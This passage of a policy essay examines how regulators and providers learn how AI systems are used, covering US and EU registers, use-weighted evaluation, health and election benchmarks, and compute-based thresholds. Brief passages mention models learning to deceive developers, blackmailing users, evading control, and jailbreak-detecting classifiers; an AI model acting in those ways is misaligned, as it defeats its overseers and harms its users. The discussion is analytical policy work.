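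The pace of the campaign is suggestive but not conclusive. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. But staff may have reviewed many of these targets in advance, and different teams could have worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

A record of which software proposed the site, what data it used, and what the reviewers saw and changed could settle the matter, but only the military and perhaps its contractors would have one. According to Air Force Times, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school. If members of Congress have to ask, a supplier is unlikely to find out by itself.

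### Federal inventories in the United States

Inventories of AI uses give Congress and the public a more regular source on civilian agencies. A presidential order of December 2020 required most federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress wrote a similar duty into law in 2022. Agencies update their inventories at least once a year and publish them, with some exceptions. An entry typically gives the use's name and purpose and whether the system is already running. Each entry is supposed to cover one use, so one model can appear several times.

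The White House's Office of Management and Budget revised the rules in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements and has no waiver must stop using the system.

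This test is fairly close to a test of function. If a federal recruiter uses a chatbot to rank 200 CVs and interviews only the top candidates, the ranking is a principal basis for the decision, whatever she calls it. The memorandum also presumes that certain uses, including screening job applicants, are high-impact, but an agency can decide in writing that the presumption is wrong in a particular case. Agencies therefore judge their own tools, as employers in New York do, though they have to record their reasons.

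Auditors have found serious gaps in the inventories. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 23 agencies. Twenty of them had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five agencies gave complete information for every use. The other 15 inventories had missing or inaccurate entries, and some included projects that the agencies later decided were not AI.

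Two months later, GAO examined how the Department of Homeland Security used AI for cybersecurity. The department's inventory listed two such uses, but officials told the auditors that one was not AI. The department reviewed proposed entries before adding them but did not confirm that they described AI. An agency's account of how much a system influences a decision deserves even more caution if the agency can be wrong about whether the system is AI.

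These audits are several years old, and reporting may have improved, but agencies also have more uses to report. In July 2025, GAO found that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282 over the same period. Part of the growth could reflect more thorough reporting.

Omissions from a public register are harder to find than errors, because an auditor needs other evidence that a use exists. The Netherlands Court of Audit gathered such evidence by asking 70 central government organisations about their AI systems. In October 2024, it reported that they had named 433 systems, only 5% of which appeared in the country's public register of algorithms. The omissions were not necessarily illegal, because many of the 433 systems were experiments and registration was not generally compulsory. But the register would have badly misled anyone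 who used it to estimate how the Dutch government was using AI.

General-purpose systems make omissions from public registers more likely. An agency could list a staff chatbot once, as a tool for "drafting and summarising", while thousands of employees use it for different jobs. The entry would be accurate at first but become incomplete once an employee pasted in benefit claims. To keep it current, the agency would have to ask staff what they use the chatbot for or examine their conversations, and it would still miss employees who use personal accounts.

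The inventories also leave out much of the most sensitive use. The Defense Department does not have to list its uses individually, so a public inventory is unlikely to describe how Maven used Claude.

### The European database

The EU AI Act provides for a mostly public database of high-risk systems. Unlike an American inventory, it relies first on providers. Before selling a high-risk system from the Annex III list, a provider must register itself and the system, including a description of the intended purpose. It must also register a system that it has exempted because the task is minor, so outsiders can at least see that it claimed the exemption.

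Deployers that are public authorities, or that act on behalf of one, must also register their use. If a ministry finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is missing from the database, it may not use the system and must tell the provider. Private employers have no duty to register their use. The database could show that a ministry ranks applicants with a particular product, but a retailer doing the same would not appear.

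The database will also miss some uses because of the legal test of purpose. If the provider of a general chatbot coherently excludes hiring, the chatbot would not appear in the database, no matter how many recruiters used it to rank applicants. It would appear only if a company that had turned it into a hiring tool registered it.

Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that the public can't read. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description could help people evade an investigation. But journalists and the people affected then can't compare an entry with what happens in practice, so a small number of officials have to do all the checking.

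### Who can catch a false statement

The table compares the main ways of learning about use from customers. It includes export controls because they show what an identity check looks like when it is written into law.

| | Who makes the statement | Who can check it | What a false statement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | The person or company that wants fewer refusals | The provider, through identity documents and any traffic it can see | Loss of access, and liability for claims by third parties |
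| Export controls | The buyer and the exporter | Government officials, including by visiting the buyer | Fines, loss of export rights, or prison |
| Contract limits | The customer, by accepting the terms | The provider, if it has logs or a right to inspect | Termination or damages, if the provider can prove a breach |
| US federal inventories | The agency using the AI | The White House, GAO and Congress; the public for published entries | Mostly criticism and orders to correct the entry |
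| EU database | The provider, and deployers in the public sector | Market surveillance authorities; the public for open entries | For providers that fail to register, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

A severe penalty does little if nobody is likely to discover the lie. If a company expects to gain $1 million from a forbidden use and has a 1% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter it. At a 50% chance, just over $2 million is enough. This calculation assumes that the company cares only about expected profit, which is too cynical for most customers, but it shows why access to evidence usually matters more than the size of the fine. Under the Defense Department's contract, Anthropic couldn't detect a breach and had far less power to punish the department than the department had to punish it.

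Trusted access seems the most promising of these methods for cybersecurity, since customers have a reason to apply and the provider can often watch what they do next. It would be a poor way to find out about hiring, because recruiters can already use chatbots without identifying themselves. They gain nothing by declaring their purpose and may take on legal duties if they do. Registers suit governments better, because the public has a strong claim to know how officials make decisions and because auditors already have access to government records.

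Contracts could provide much better evidence if they required records as well as promises. A provider could require a customer in a sensitive field to log what the model proposed and what a person did with it, and to let an independent inspector compare a sample of the logs with the stated use. The provider would not have to read the logs. For classified work, the inspector could be a government watchdog with the necessary clearance, such as the department's own inspector general. The risk scores that Claude Gov already records would be a natural starting point, although a score for one prompt reveals much less than a record of the decision that the prompt informed.

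## Testing a system for the use it is put to

Evaluators can begin use-based evaluation with only a rough list of a system's uses and each one's share of total use. They choose the uses that matter and collect realistic tasks from each. They run these tasks on the system as people actually use it, with the same instructions, tools and filters. They then weight the results by how often each use occurs and how serious an error would be.

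### Weighting errors by frequency and cost

The expected harm per task is a sum over all the uses:

expected harm = sum of (share of use × error rate × cost per error)

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of ordinary tasks wrong, and each error does 1 unit of harm. It gets 30% of medical-urgency questions wrong, such as whether someone's chest pain can wait until morning. These questions are 2% of its use, and each error on them does 100 units of harm.

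- Ordinary tasks: 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.049
- Medical urgency: 0.02 × 0.30 × 100 = 0.60

The total is about 0.65, and 92% of it comes from 2% of use. The chatbot's overall error rate of 5.5% does not show this. Halving the errors on ordinary tasks would prevent only as much harm as lowering the medical error rate from 30% to 28.8%.

The result depends heavily on the estimated shares. If an uncorrected error in the usage classifier puts medical urgency at 0.5% of use, the estimated harm falls to about 0.20. The weight of 100 is even less certain, since it is a judgement about how bad it is to tell someone with a heart attack to wait. With a weight of 10, the estimated harm would be about 0.11, and medical questions would account for just over half of it.

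These uncertainties can matter less when comparing two systems than when estimating total harm. Suppose a second chatbot gets only 3% of ordinary tasks wrong but 40% of the medical questions.

| | Overall error rate at a 2% medical share | Expected harm at a 2% share | Expected harm at a 0.5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 5.5% | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Second chatbot | 3.7% | 0.83 | 0.23 |

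The second chatbot makes fewer mistakes but does more harm at either share of medical urgency. It would be the better choice only if medical urgency made up less than about 0.2% of use. A clinic choosing between the two can therefore rely on a poor estimate of the share, but a regulator who wants to know how much harm the chatbot does needs a good one.

Rare uses also need more than their share of the test. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would contain about 20 medical-urgency questions, too few to measure a 30% error rate to better than about 20 percentage points either way. With 500 such questions, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, and the evaluator can restore the true share when adding up the harm. (Averages of this kind don't suit tests for dangerous capability, where one success may be enough to cause a disaster.)

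### Common benchmarks and recorded use

In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) compared the benchmarks that AI companies report with what people ask AI to do. They grouped work tasks from a survey of Danish workers into six kinds of use, then checked the groups against a dataset that maps more than four million Claude prompts to occupational tasks. The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts, and each fitted at least one of the six kinds. The rest of the prompts were spread across almost 35,000 tasks, so no fixed list of test questions could include them all.

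The table shows the share of use in those 100 tasks that involved each kind, and the benchmark Miller and Tang considered the best match. The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several kinds.

| Kind of use | Share | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Votes between web pages that two models built |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None in wide use |
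| Generating text and ideas | 25.5% | Votes between two pieces of creative writing |
| Finding information | 16.6% | Short factual questions |
| Summarising | 16.6% | Finding planted passages in a long text |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None in wide use |

Reviewing work, the closest of the six kinds of use to ranking applicants, was the second most common and had no widely used benchmark. The 58.9% figure probably overstates the gap, because Miller and Tang count fixing faulty software as both technical assistance and reviewing work, and coding benchmarks test it. They also suspect that programmers are overrepresented because programmers send many prompts per job. Some of the matches between benchmarks and uses are also weak, since a model could find a planted passage without being able to summarise the text around it.

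### GDPval and the choice of tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from real work. It starts with nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, then selects the 44 occupations within them that pay the most in total wages and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned things they had produced at work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average.

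For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

The newest results come from the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, in which Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives models a command line and a web browser and compares their work blind. The ranking includes models released in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. With margins of error of about 26 points, these three are practically tied. Claude Fable 5.2 is sixth at 1830. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so the 36-point gap between first and sixth place means the leader would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Because the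 ratings are relative, they don't show how far the leaders have moved beyond the 47.6%.

GDPval's tasks are real work, but they are not weighted by recorded use. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations by wages because usage data lag behind what models can do, and they wanted to measure economic relevance before adoption. This choice is sensible for forecasting, but it makes the overall score a poor estimate of how well a system serves its current users.

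Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, dispute the choice of occupations. They call it a mistake to base such a benchmark on shares of economic output, because they expect early AI revenue to concentrate in a few sectors. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. That selection may suit an investor, but a regulator worried about decisions on public benefits would want government included.

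GDPval also leaves out tasks that require access to personal information or communication between people, so ranking 200 real CVs is outside its scope. Its tasks are fully specified, whereas the recruiter asked for "the strongest first" without saying what the applicants should be strong at. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

### Testing answers to health questions

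OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for judging the answers in each conversation, such as whether the model refers an emergency to urgent care. A language model wrote most of the conversations, based on situations physicians had listed. This is a good way to cover rare emergencies, but the number of emergencies in the test does not show how often real users have them.

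A newer version, HealthBench Professional, tests models on work that clinicians do. About a third of its examples come from physicians deliberately trying to make models fail, according to Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 63.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%. The scores measure how well answers meet physicians' criteria on a difficult set of examples, so 63.4% doesn't mean that more than a third of the model's answers to ordinary medical questions are wrong.

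OpenAI can also measure errors in live use, at a scale no outside evaluator can match. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and automated monitors check the answers for factual problems. The share of answers with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months, but this figure gives a wrong vitamin dose the same weight as a missed heart attack. In the example with two kinds of task, removing 71% of the errors on ordinary tasks would reduce expected harm by only about 5%.

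In the same publication, physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above those other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access, and found fewer missed warning signs in the model's answers. But good answers may not lead to good decisions. In the British trial of medical scenarios, the models did well on their own, but people using them usually chose the wrong action. A test of medical advice for the public should therefore include members of the public, at least for the questions where an error would do the most harm.

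### Testing the version people use

The same model can perform quite differently in different products. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026) lists a score of 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that ran on GPT-5.4, and 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone. The older GPT-5 scored 46.2. Building the model into a product for clinicians added 10.9 points, while moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 added 1.9. A hospital that looked up only the base model's score would underestimate the product. If a hospital used the base model through the API, it might overestimate its own system by going by the product's score.

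Evaluators still often test systems through programming interfaces, which let them send thousands of questions automatically. OpenAI warns that its published scores come from its research environment or its programming interface, where answers may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the instructions and tools differ.

The choice of channel led to a dispute over a test of voting information before the November 2026 US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the test, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned. Researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In a separate count, 5.9%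 of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers, Microsoft's Copilot in a quarter, and ChatGPT in a tenth. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The testers said they got similar results from the web version.

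Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, and testers have known about the problem for years. A group that tested five models before the 2024 election acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers* that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as web chatbots. But if the web results were comparable, the missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. Evaluators could settle such a dispute by asking both versions the same questions. If the true error rates were one in three and one in four, they would need about 460 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

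The results also depend on how closely the questions match what voters ask. Autocomplete suggestions are real searches, but people may write longer messages to a chatbot, mention where they live, and keep pushing for an answer. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in NPR's own test, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed. A test that asks each question once would probably miss this behaviour. The risk to a typical voter also depends on how many voters use each service, so the 13.9% does not measure it.

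### When uses change faster than tests

Critics can object that a use-based test will be out of date by the time anyone finishes it, and people do change how they use these systems quickly. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines business customers' use of its most capable reasoning models. Weekly requests to those models grew 3.5-fold per active user between 20 April and 22 November, while all requests grew 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). OpenAI released three families of models in that period.

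The systems' behaviour can change just as fast. Over the whole voting study, the AI services cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October alone they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media.

Careful tests are also slow. The GDPval graders made nine comparisons per task for each model, and each comparison took over an hour on average, so judging one model on 220 tasks took roughly 2,000 hours of expert work. An automated grader is much faster and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%).

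But evaluators don't have to rebuild the test when use changes. If they report an error rate for each use, anyone can apply new weights. If medical urgency grew from 2% to 4% of use, the expected harm in the earlier example would rise from 0.65 to about 1.25, and evaluators could calculate this without testing the chatbot again. Providers already publish some suitable usage data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) announced figures on consumers' use of ChatGPT for 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which researchers can follow over time.

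Reweighting old test results can't reveal errors in a use that nobody has tested, or in a model that has changed since the test. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the high-stakes questions after each major update and keep adding recent requests from users who agree to share them. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring in politics. This seems right for voting information in particular, because a correct answer about a deadline can be wrong by the next election.

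### Whether tests of general ability are enough

The opposite objection is that use-based tests are unnecessary because a model that does well on general tests will do well at most jobs. This is partly true, since capable models tend to be better than much weaker ones at nearly everything. A general test is also cheaper than a separate test for every use.

OpenAI's study of business customers offers limited support for using benchmarks to make predictions. Departments where a new model improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of the most capable models faster, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. The study measured how much people used the models, not how well the models did the work.

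General scores are less helpful for choosing among the leading models. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists six models' scores on both HealthBench Professional and Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a general measure that combines several tests.

| | Intelligence Index | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 56.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 60.9% |
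| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7 | 52.1% |

The two rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09. The model with the highest general score came fourth on health, and the model with the highest health score came fourth in general ability. Six models are too few to establish a rule, and OpenAI designed the health test and ran it on its competitors' models. A wider range of models, including much older ones, would probably show a stronger relationship, but buyers usually choose among current models like these.

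A general score also depends on which uses it covers and how much weight each gets. GPT-6 Astra scored 4.5 points below Claude Fable 5.1 on the version of the index in the table. After Artificial Analysis replaced one test and added another in September 2026, the two models tied at 53. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the current weights as 25% each for knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, and acknowledges that the index may not apply directly to every use. These weights don't match the work of most offices, since few spend a quarter of their time on science.

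An employer choosing a chatbot to draft letters could reasonably rely on such an index, because the leading models all write well and somebody will read each letter before sending it. The index would be a poor basis for choosing a system to rank applicants. In Gao and colleagues' résumé audit, the bias changed direction between model generations, so an employer can't assume that a more capable model will treat applicants fairly.

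## Whether capability triggers avoid the problem

Lawmakers could avoid asking how people use a system by regulating what its model can do. A capability trigger is a rule whose duties start when a model passes a threshold of tested ability, or of training compute (the total number of calculations used to train the model) as a stand-in for ability. Some laws also consider the developer's size. A regulator can apply any of these rules without knowing, for example, whether a recruiter has pasted CVs into a chatbot.

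### What each trigger measures

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for models about as capable as the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would reach the EU's threshold in a little over five weeks.

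The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider of a model in this class must evaluate it (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers since 2 August 2026.

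*California SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same number. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures somebody, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

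A developer above the compute threshold has further duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. An employer with billions in revenue could therefore use the most capable model in the world to rank job applicants and have no duties under either law.

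The safety frameworks contain triggers based on a model's tested abilities. A company might test, for example, how much a model helps people plan how to make a biological weapon, and apply stronger safeguards if the results cross a threshold. Both states let the company choose the thresholds, and it can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments.

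| Trigger | What it measures | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (EU AI Act) | Training compute | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| 10^26 operations (SB 53 and the RAISE Act) | Training compute | Publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents |
| 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue (SB 53 and the RAISE Act) | Training compute and company size | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
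| Tested capability (company frameworks) | Performance on dangerous tasks | Apply the safeguards the company has set for that level |

### The argument for starting from capability

A developer can test a model before releasing it, when there are no customers to ask about and no conversations to read. The result also doesn't depend on what anybody calls the product. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent can do so whether the sales material says "research assistant" or "wellness companion". (The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also appeal to capability, but only as evidence of the provider's purpose.)

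Heim and Koessler defend training compute as the best first filter. It is inexpensive to calculate, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it without learning trade secrets. It is also fairly hard to cheat, because training with less compute usually produces a less capable model. But they call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it to decide which models deserve scrutiny, then choose safeguards based on evaluations of those models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise argues that laws rely on compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

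Regulators also have few developers to supervise. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. A regulator can identify all of them, whereas New York City could not determine which of its employers used hiring software.

Testing a model's abilities before release is difficult, however. A model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it poorly, so failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. Many models also perform better when they can use more computing power to work through a problem, so the result depends on how much the testers let them use. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like an unimproved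 one trained with up to 2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered directly by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. This seems a serious problem, since developers currently do much of the looking. It is a good argument for using compute or company size to decide which developers the law covers, and then requiring only those developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

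### Regulating uses or companies instead

Wang and colleagues, who generally favor regulating uses, object that a model's size or training compute doesn't correspond to any particular harm. A law against discriminatory hiring can require an audit of selection rates, but it is much less clear what a law should require of a model just because its training took 10^26 operations, so legislators tend to ask for documentation.

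Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on uses can burden far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and most business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system's decisions could materially affect somebody's access to a job or service. They argue that the bill defined decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment before posting a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees it. This is a good criticism of the bill but a weaker one of use-based rules in general, because legislators can define decisions more narrowly, as the EU did with its exceptions for minor tasks.

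They also argue that some dangers don't arise from any use. A model might learn to deceive its developer during training, and if a model later blackmails its own user, it would make little sense to impose duties on that user.

Their alternative is to regulate companies. Their sample legal text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. A rule aimed at the company could cover careless handling of a valuable algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or dozens of small models working together, all of which a threshold for a single model would miss.

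When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, it defined a large developer partly by more than $100 million in spending on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state has since replaced this with the $500 million revenue test. A new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing would have met the old definition but now escapes the heavier duties.

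Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different harms in mind. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape control. They explicitly leave aside narrower systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and accept that some rules on uses may be necessary. People have little reason to prefer their approach if they are worried about unfair rejections, or to start from a list of uses if they are worried about a stolen model.

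### The harmful uses behind a list of capabilities

A capability trigger requires someone to decide which of a model's many abilities count. In SB 53, that choice is in the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents where a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Critics can fairly object that most of this list describes harmful uses, so the law depends on an answer to the question it was supposed to avoid, which is how a model is used.

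To set a capability trigger, legislators only need to know that somebody could use a model to make a weapon, not which customer is doing so. They can decide once, in public and before any harm occurs, which capabilities should trigger regulation. That is much easier than working out how a particular recruiter used a model's ranking of candidates. Capability triggers can also cover a model's ability to evade control, which isn't a use that anyone intends.

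A capability trigger can determine who has to prepare for a disaster, but after one happens, investigators still have to establish what the model was used for. SB 53 excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it, and it also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Officials can't apply either exclusion without learning what the model did and for whom. Investigators of the Minab strike would face the same difficulty, since accounts differ on what Claude contributed to the targeting software.

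The harms on the EU's list depend more on how a model is used. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, as well as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A developer can test whether a model writes persuasive messages, but a vaccination campaign and a romance scam can both use that ability, and a persuasion test can't measure how much of the persuasion will be harmful. To assess that risk, a provider needs some idea of who uses the model and for what.

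The transparency reports also reintroduce the developer's stated purpose, because both states require developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. For a general chatbot, that statement may be as uninformative as the documents the EU uses to determine a system's purpose.

### Safeguards that judge individual requests

A capability threshold may not require access to users' data, but the safeguards it triggers often do. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, but could no longer rule this out.

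ASL-3 has two parts. The security standard protects the model's weights from theft, and the deployment standard makes the model harder to use for catastrophic harm. In a safeguards plan for meeting ASL-3, Anthropic relies on classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time and more powerful ones that search for attempted jailbreaks afterwards. It also exempts some users from these classifiers' restrictions.

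Testing a model's capabilities therefore leads to testing each request. The provider has to read what people write, accept some false alarms, and decide who deserves an exemption. If a vaccine researcher asks for one, Anthropic needs to know who she is and probably what she is working on. A capability trigger was supposed to avoid these difficulties, but they still arise after the law or framework has decided which models to protect.

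Defenders of capability triggers have a good reply on weapons. Anthropic's weapons classifiers restrict certain content whatever the user's purpose, so they don't need to distinguish a curious student from a terrorist. The trigger also limits monitoring. If a small model can't give useful help with a weapon, its provider doesn't need to check conversations for attempts to build one. The security standard avoids the problem completely, because protecting the weights from theft doesn't require knowing what customers do.

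The argument that capability triggers avoid the need to determine purpose is much weaker for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same content. A provider can use a threshold for hacking ability to decide when to worry, but must then fall back on identity checks, linked sessions and other imperfect evidence of purpose.

### A harmful system with almost no capability

Australia's Robodebt scheme did enormous harm with simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to find supposed welfare overpayments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight. If the numbers differed, the person had to explain the difference or face a debt.

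Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The software would flag her for hiding income while on benefits, although she had reported every dollar correctly.

In November 2019, the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully raise a debt this way. In 2020, it agreed to refund about A$721 million. In 2023, the royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

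No capability trigger would have covered Robodebt. Nobody trained a model for it, so its training compute was zero, and an evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities would have found only simple arithmetic, such as division by 26. The harm came from the software's function, which was to produce debts from averages and leave poor people to disprove them. The official name for part of the scheme, the "Online Compliance Intervention", gave little hint of this.

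Heim and Koessler anticipate this kind of objection. They acknowledge that systems with little compute can be dangerous, and say that most requirements in a full set of AI rules should not depend on compute. Dividing the rules this way is reasonable, but it means that regulators still have to find out what a system does in decisions about benefits, hiring and credit.

Robodebt is also a hard case for use-based AI law. The EU AI Act lists decisions about public benefits among its high-risk uses, but its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so a European ministry could argue that the same scheme wasn't AI. Ordinary administrative law stopped the Australian scheme, but only after people had been receiving debt letters for about four years. It could do so because a court could consider whether the government had enough evidence for a debt without deciding what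 kind of software had calculated it.

### Compute as a fading proxy

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that more efficient algorithms gradually reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed compute threshold may come to correspond to a different level of risk.

Suppose a dangerous ability currently requires 2 × 10^26 training operations, and that the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. After one year, a developer could produce the ability with about 7 × 10^25 operations and stay below California's threshold. After three years, it could stay below the EU's as well. The danger would be at least as great, because many more companies could afford the training.

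Something like this has already happened. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI then released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly used too little compute for the bill to have covered it. Caputo (2025) warns of serious consequences for rules based on the main training run if most progress no longer comes from making that run larger.

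The compute of the largest models has risen about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. A threshold can therefore cover unremarkable large models while missing capable small ones.

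Distillation makes the second problem worse. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Suppose training the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations and training the student took 2 × 10^25. If only the student's training counts, the student is above the EU's threshold but far below California's. If the teacher's training counts too, the total is 3.2 × 10^26 and the student is above both thresholds.

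The New York State Senate's original bill counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, and the version the governor signed in December 2025 kept this rule for distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million. The amended definition, which closely follows California's, no longer mentions distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models, and warns that leaving out discarded or repeated training work would let developers hide much of what they did. Even a strict counting rule depends on developers disclosing which teacher they used, and a company that distils a competitor's model through fraudulent accounts is unlikely to do so.

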